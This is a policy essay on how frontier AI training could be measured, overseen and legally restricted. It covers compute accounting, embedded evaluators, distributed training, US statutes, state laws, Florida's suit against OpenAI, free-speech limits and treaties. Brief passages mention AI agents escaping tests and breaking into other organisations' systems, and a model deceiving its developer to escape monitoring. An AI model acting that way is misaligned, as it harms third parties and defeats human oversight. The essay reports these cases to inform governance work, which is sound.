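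In September 2026 Anthropic published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. For the week of 13 to 20 July, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

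Any such numbers are useful, but these cover one week and use the company's own definition of safety. The safety share is also about as small as the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve, so an audit of that accuracy might not detect it if Anthropic stopped its safety work altogether. It would be much better at detecting a change in a big category, such as a cut in capabilities research from two-thirds of the total to a fifth.

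Outsiders can roughly check a developer's compute totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how its analysts estimate the compute that each leading developer uses for research and for running its models. If a developer left a large data centre out of its accounts, its total might not match such an estimate, but the estimates are too uncertain to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

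### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September and wrote that the first evaluators had started work by the end of November. He wants a federal law to require such evaluators at other companies.

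Anthropic plans to use several outside organisations as evaluators and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. This partly solves the problem that racks look identical whatever they are running, because an evaluator can read the code, check the logs and ask an engineer what a job is for. Falsifying a record is also riskier when someone working in the same building might notice.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that the people Anthropic invites in lack. Lying to a bank examiner is a crime, and the regulator can order a bank to stop an activity. Anthropic can end its arrangement at any time, and other companies can decline to start one.

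Banking also shows that supervisors can miss serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. Traders had understated their losses, and the examiners had not followed up on warning signs in the bank's own reports. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see things as its staff do, which is a reason to rotate them.

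METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had high-level access to Anthropic for an early assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers.

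That is a legitimate concern, and METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether they affected its findings, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR added that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence, so more access would not have settled everything. A government supervisor could see the full evidence and act on it without publishing it, but would need enough expertise to interpret it.

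### Training spread over many sites

Premises licences are designed for work that happens in a few large buildings. Ordinary pretraining comes close to this, because the chips must constantly exchange results and the Internet is far too slow for that. But researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine what they have learned. In the company's test with eight groups, DiLoCo cut communication 500-fold with no loss of quality.

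Large developers also link their own data centres with fast private cables. This is less of a problem for licensing, because each site is still big and the regulator could count linked sites together. A training run over the ordinary Internet, on chips that belong to many people, is harder to license.

Decentralised training runs are still small. One of the largest produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Templar released in March 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/210 of 10²⁶. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs.

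But Sevilla also found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. A run would reach a fixed threshold much sooner, particularly if algorithms also kept improving sixfold a year:

| Yearly growth of the largest decentralised runs | Time from March 2026 to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2026 |
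|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 5-fold | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 2-fold | 7.7 years | 2.2 years |

The first row probably overstates the problem for regulators. Growing 20-fold from a few dozen chips is easy, but the next steps require finding tens of thousands of chips and persuading their owners to lend them. The last column also assumes that decentralised training benefits as much from new algorithms as ordinary training does, although developers keep many of their best methods secret. Still, even at the slowest growth rate in the table, decentralised training becomes a concern within a few years, because most of that growth comes from better algorithms.

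Splitting a training run among many sites removes the need for a large building but not the need for chips. Someone hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could split 29,000 H100s among 40 sites, each with about 725 chips and a megawatt of power. An analyst using satellite images would have little chance of telling these sites from ordinary commercial buildings. In practice the run would need more chips, because slow connections between sites would leave them idle some of the time.

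The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, is confident that inspectors would catch illicit training distributed across several sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site could uncover evidence of its connections to the others and so expose the whole network. An evader could disguise the traffic between sites, but would have to do so at every site for months.

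That argument depends on an agreement letting the United States and China inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and no such agreement exists. Without one, officials would do better to start with the sales and rental records for the 29,000 chips than to search for 40 unremarkable buildings.

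## Legal power over domestic AI training

No federal law requires permission to own AI chips or to train models on them. If officials traced 29,000 chips to forty buildings in Texas, they could not order the owners to switch them off merely because someone was training a model on them. The older controls on research rest on much clearer statutes, which forbid holding enriched uranium, select agents or human embryos without a licence or registration.

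American chip controls mainly govern exports and foreign customers, so officials who wanted to stop an American company's training run would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed these laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from when President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force. The institute concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing chips, training and release would need new legislation. Existing laws could still cover part of such a system.

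### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for "national defense", a phrase that now covers many kinds of emergency. Biden's order used the act's power to collect information. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners also had to report any data centre cluster able to do 10²⁰ operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s.

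That was the closest the federal government has come to a general rule on AI training, but it only required companies to report. A company that disclosed an alarming test result could continue training. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A future president could bring the reporting duty back, because the power to collect information comes from the act. Critics of Biden's order argued that the act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument weak, but noted that officials had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry, whereas Biden's order required reports with no end date. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

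Another part of the act could stop a training run. It lets the president make companies put certain contracts first and "allocate" materials and facilities. In theory, the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety rules, or order the others to give priority to different work. LawAI considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act to get masks and ventilators made faster. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to get Anthropic's models on the military's terms. Presidents have nearly always used the act to get more of something, and a judge asked to approve a ban on training would see that history.

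The act may be more useful to developers that want to slow down together. Competitors who agree to limit their output risk an antitrust case, but the act gives them a defence if the president has approved the agreement. LawAI suggests that developers could use this to agree to pause larger training runs or set a pace for them. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits, which makes such an agreement more plausible than it was, though a developer that refused to join would be free to continue.

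Export law also applies to some activity inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there can count as an export, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. But this rule would only restrict who could work on a training run.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. It opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October,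 the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

A deception case over a broken safety promise would be simpler to bring than an unfairness case, but the developer could then promise less and keep training. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A case in which an AI agent escaped a test and broke into a company's computers might meet that standard. Unfairness would be much harder to prove for a training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

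The FTC has sometimes gone further than policing advertisements. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models that the company had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Those models were already finished, so the case is weak support for stopping a training run in advance. But FTC settlements often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A settlement requiring such assessments of a developer's future training seems more realistic than an order to stop.

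### State frontier AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have applied before training began. The developer of a very large model would first have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure:

| What a large frontier developer must do in California | When |
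|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | At all times, including when it uses a model internally |
| Publish a report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

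None of these duties lets an official delay a training run. The safety framework comes closest, because a company that promises in it to pause training at some level of capability breaks the law if it does not pause. But the company writes its own framework and may remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

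Under the incident rule, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury. The law may therefore not have covered some of the break-ins of 2026.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. It takes effect at the start of 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a similar law, and none of the three states requires a licence to train a model.

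### Florida's request to halt development

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the most direct attempt to stop AI development through the courts, began as a case about a product. The state sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court of Highlands County on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy non-profit EPIC, Florida wanted the court to enforce the state's deceptive practices law, restrict the collection of children's data and declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

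OpenAI moved Florida's suit against the company to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the federal court sent the suit back to state court because it had no jurisdiction over the state's claims (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

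On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion cites OpenAI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

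Florida's best argument may be that the defendants partly agree with it. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts a news report, says the motion quotes an OpenAI essay and a letter from 1,300 AI workers, both of which support enforced slowdowns if necessary. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That pause makes a court order look less burdensome but also less urgent.

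The request still seems unlikely to succeed in full. Florida's original complaint is about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians, and a model in training in another state has no customers in Florida. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Judges also disagree about public nuisance, an old doctrine for things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend the doctrine to a lawful product.

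Even a judge sympathetic to the lawsuit would have to decide who should approve OpenAI's guardrails and by what standard, which is a regulator's job. The lawsuit may matter more for the documents it forces OpenAI to produce.

### Whether training is protected speech

Any law restricting training would probably face a First Amendment challenge. AI companies already use the amendment in ordinary lawsuits. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow is arguing that OpenAI cannot use it as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

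*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat rules requiring government approval to train and release models, and rules requiring secrecy for dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher, who both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, expect courts to uphold the approval rules. The First Amendment does not protect chips, because they are not speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that developers write and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights.

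Mark and Scher base their distinction on *Bernstein*, a case about an encryption program whose author needed a government licence to publish it. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for the author because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Mark and Scher contrast this with code that only instructs a machine. Comparing model weights to that kind of code is reasonable, because nobody reads billions of weights to learn what a developer thinks. But the ruling never became binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

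Other legal authorities are less favourable to regulators. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech even though a computer could run it. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, with the computer scientist Peter Henderson, argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects most AI output because of the rights of the people who create the programs and those who read the output. An opponent of training limits could add that a government may not restrict speech by targeting the equipment used to produce it, citing the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

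A developer who won that point might still lose the case. The court in *Corley* upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Courts call such a rule content-neutral, and the government need only show that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A duty to notify officials of any training run above a certain number of operations should pass easily. A rule against training models to express particular political views would be content-based and almost certainly fail. A ban on training with pathogen data is harder to classify because it singles out a subject, but to prevent a physical danger.

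A rule requiring research to be kept secret would face a much stricter test. Mark and Scher point out that courts presume a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger. Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information on nuclear weapons even when a private person works it out. The government would have to persuade a judge that a paper on training methods posed a comparable danger. That would be difficult if the paper described a general efficiency improvement, which helps a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one.

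If courts treated a model as speech, an approval law might also be unable to put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law puts it on the drug company. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. In 2002 the Court held that content-neutral permit rules don't need these safeguards, so an AI law would be legally safer if it based approval on security and measured hazards rather than on what a model may say.

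### Delegation and due process

A president who tried to license training under an old statute would also face the Supreme Court's position, held since 2022, that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would need a new act. A February 2026 decision supports them, holding that a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports did not allow tariffs. LawAI had listed the same law among the more promising existing powers over AI.

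The new act would also have to let officials change the details quickly. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. One set of changes to APHIS's pathogen list took more than four years, which suggests they are right. Congress could write a compute threshold into the statute and let an agency lower it, but the statute would have to grant that power explicitly.

They consider due process a smaller problem, as long as the law states what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence has a stronger claim to a hearing than a first-time applicant. In an emergency, officials can usually suspend a licence first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Delays are expensive for a developer with idle chips. At $2 an hour each, 29,000 rented H100s cost about $1.4 million a day, so a month's wait for a hearing would cost more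 than $40 million.

### Federal pre-emption of state law

A valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can reserve a whole subject for itself. Developers want a single national standard for AI, since fifty state standards would be costly to follow. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 would have overridden some state AI laws.

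The law on nuclear power suggests which state powers might survive federal preemption. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate reactor safety, but it let California keep a moratorium on new reactors because the state's reasons were economic. A year later it held that federal law did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. If Congress treated AI the same way, states would lose their frontier safety laws but could still refuse a data centre over its electricity use, and injured people could still sue under state law.

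The effect of a federal law overriding state AI rules would depend largely on its wording. The public would lose little if the law replaced those rules with stronger ones. If it cancelled them without a replacement, California's reports on internal use would end, because no federal statute requires them. Florida's lawsuit might survive a law that pre-empted only AI-specific rules, because deceptive-practices and nuisance law apply to every business. The September ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides some of the claims.

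States can also pre-empt city laws. California's law bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not pass an AI version of Cambridge's ordinance on recombinant DNA.

### Training in other countries

A state or country can sometimes regulate work beyond its borders by setting conditions on what is sold within them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all such pigs in other states. A similar law could require any model sold in California to have been trained under certain rules. It would not affect a developer that kept its model for itself.

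The United States can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. LawAI describes export rules that require Americans to get a licence before they support foreign weapons programmes or some kinds of chipmaking in China. Congress could extend these rules to large training runs, which would make it harder for an American developer to escape a domestic law by moving its engineers to the Persian Gulf. The extended rules could do little about a Chinese company with Chinese staff and chips.

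The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, does not fill this gap. It opened for signature in 2024 and concerns human rights and democracy. It largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, as aviation bodies do. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country and would not export chips to it. This could pressure a country that depends on trade, but the United States and China are large enough to resist it.

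The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, proposed a stricter treaty in 2025, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so an unmonitored cluster could do little training. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, so the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. The research restriction is the part most likely to fail in an American court, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

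The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because its inspectors visit private factories. The United States ratified it in 1997, but Congress had to pass a law the next year to make companies report their chemicals and to let inspectors enter with a warrant if an owner refused. A treaty on AI training would need a similar law before inspectors could enter an American data centre without the owner's consent.
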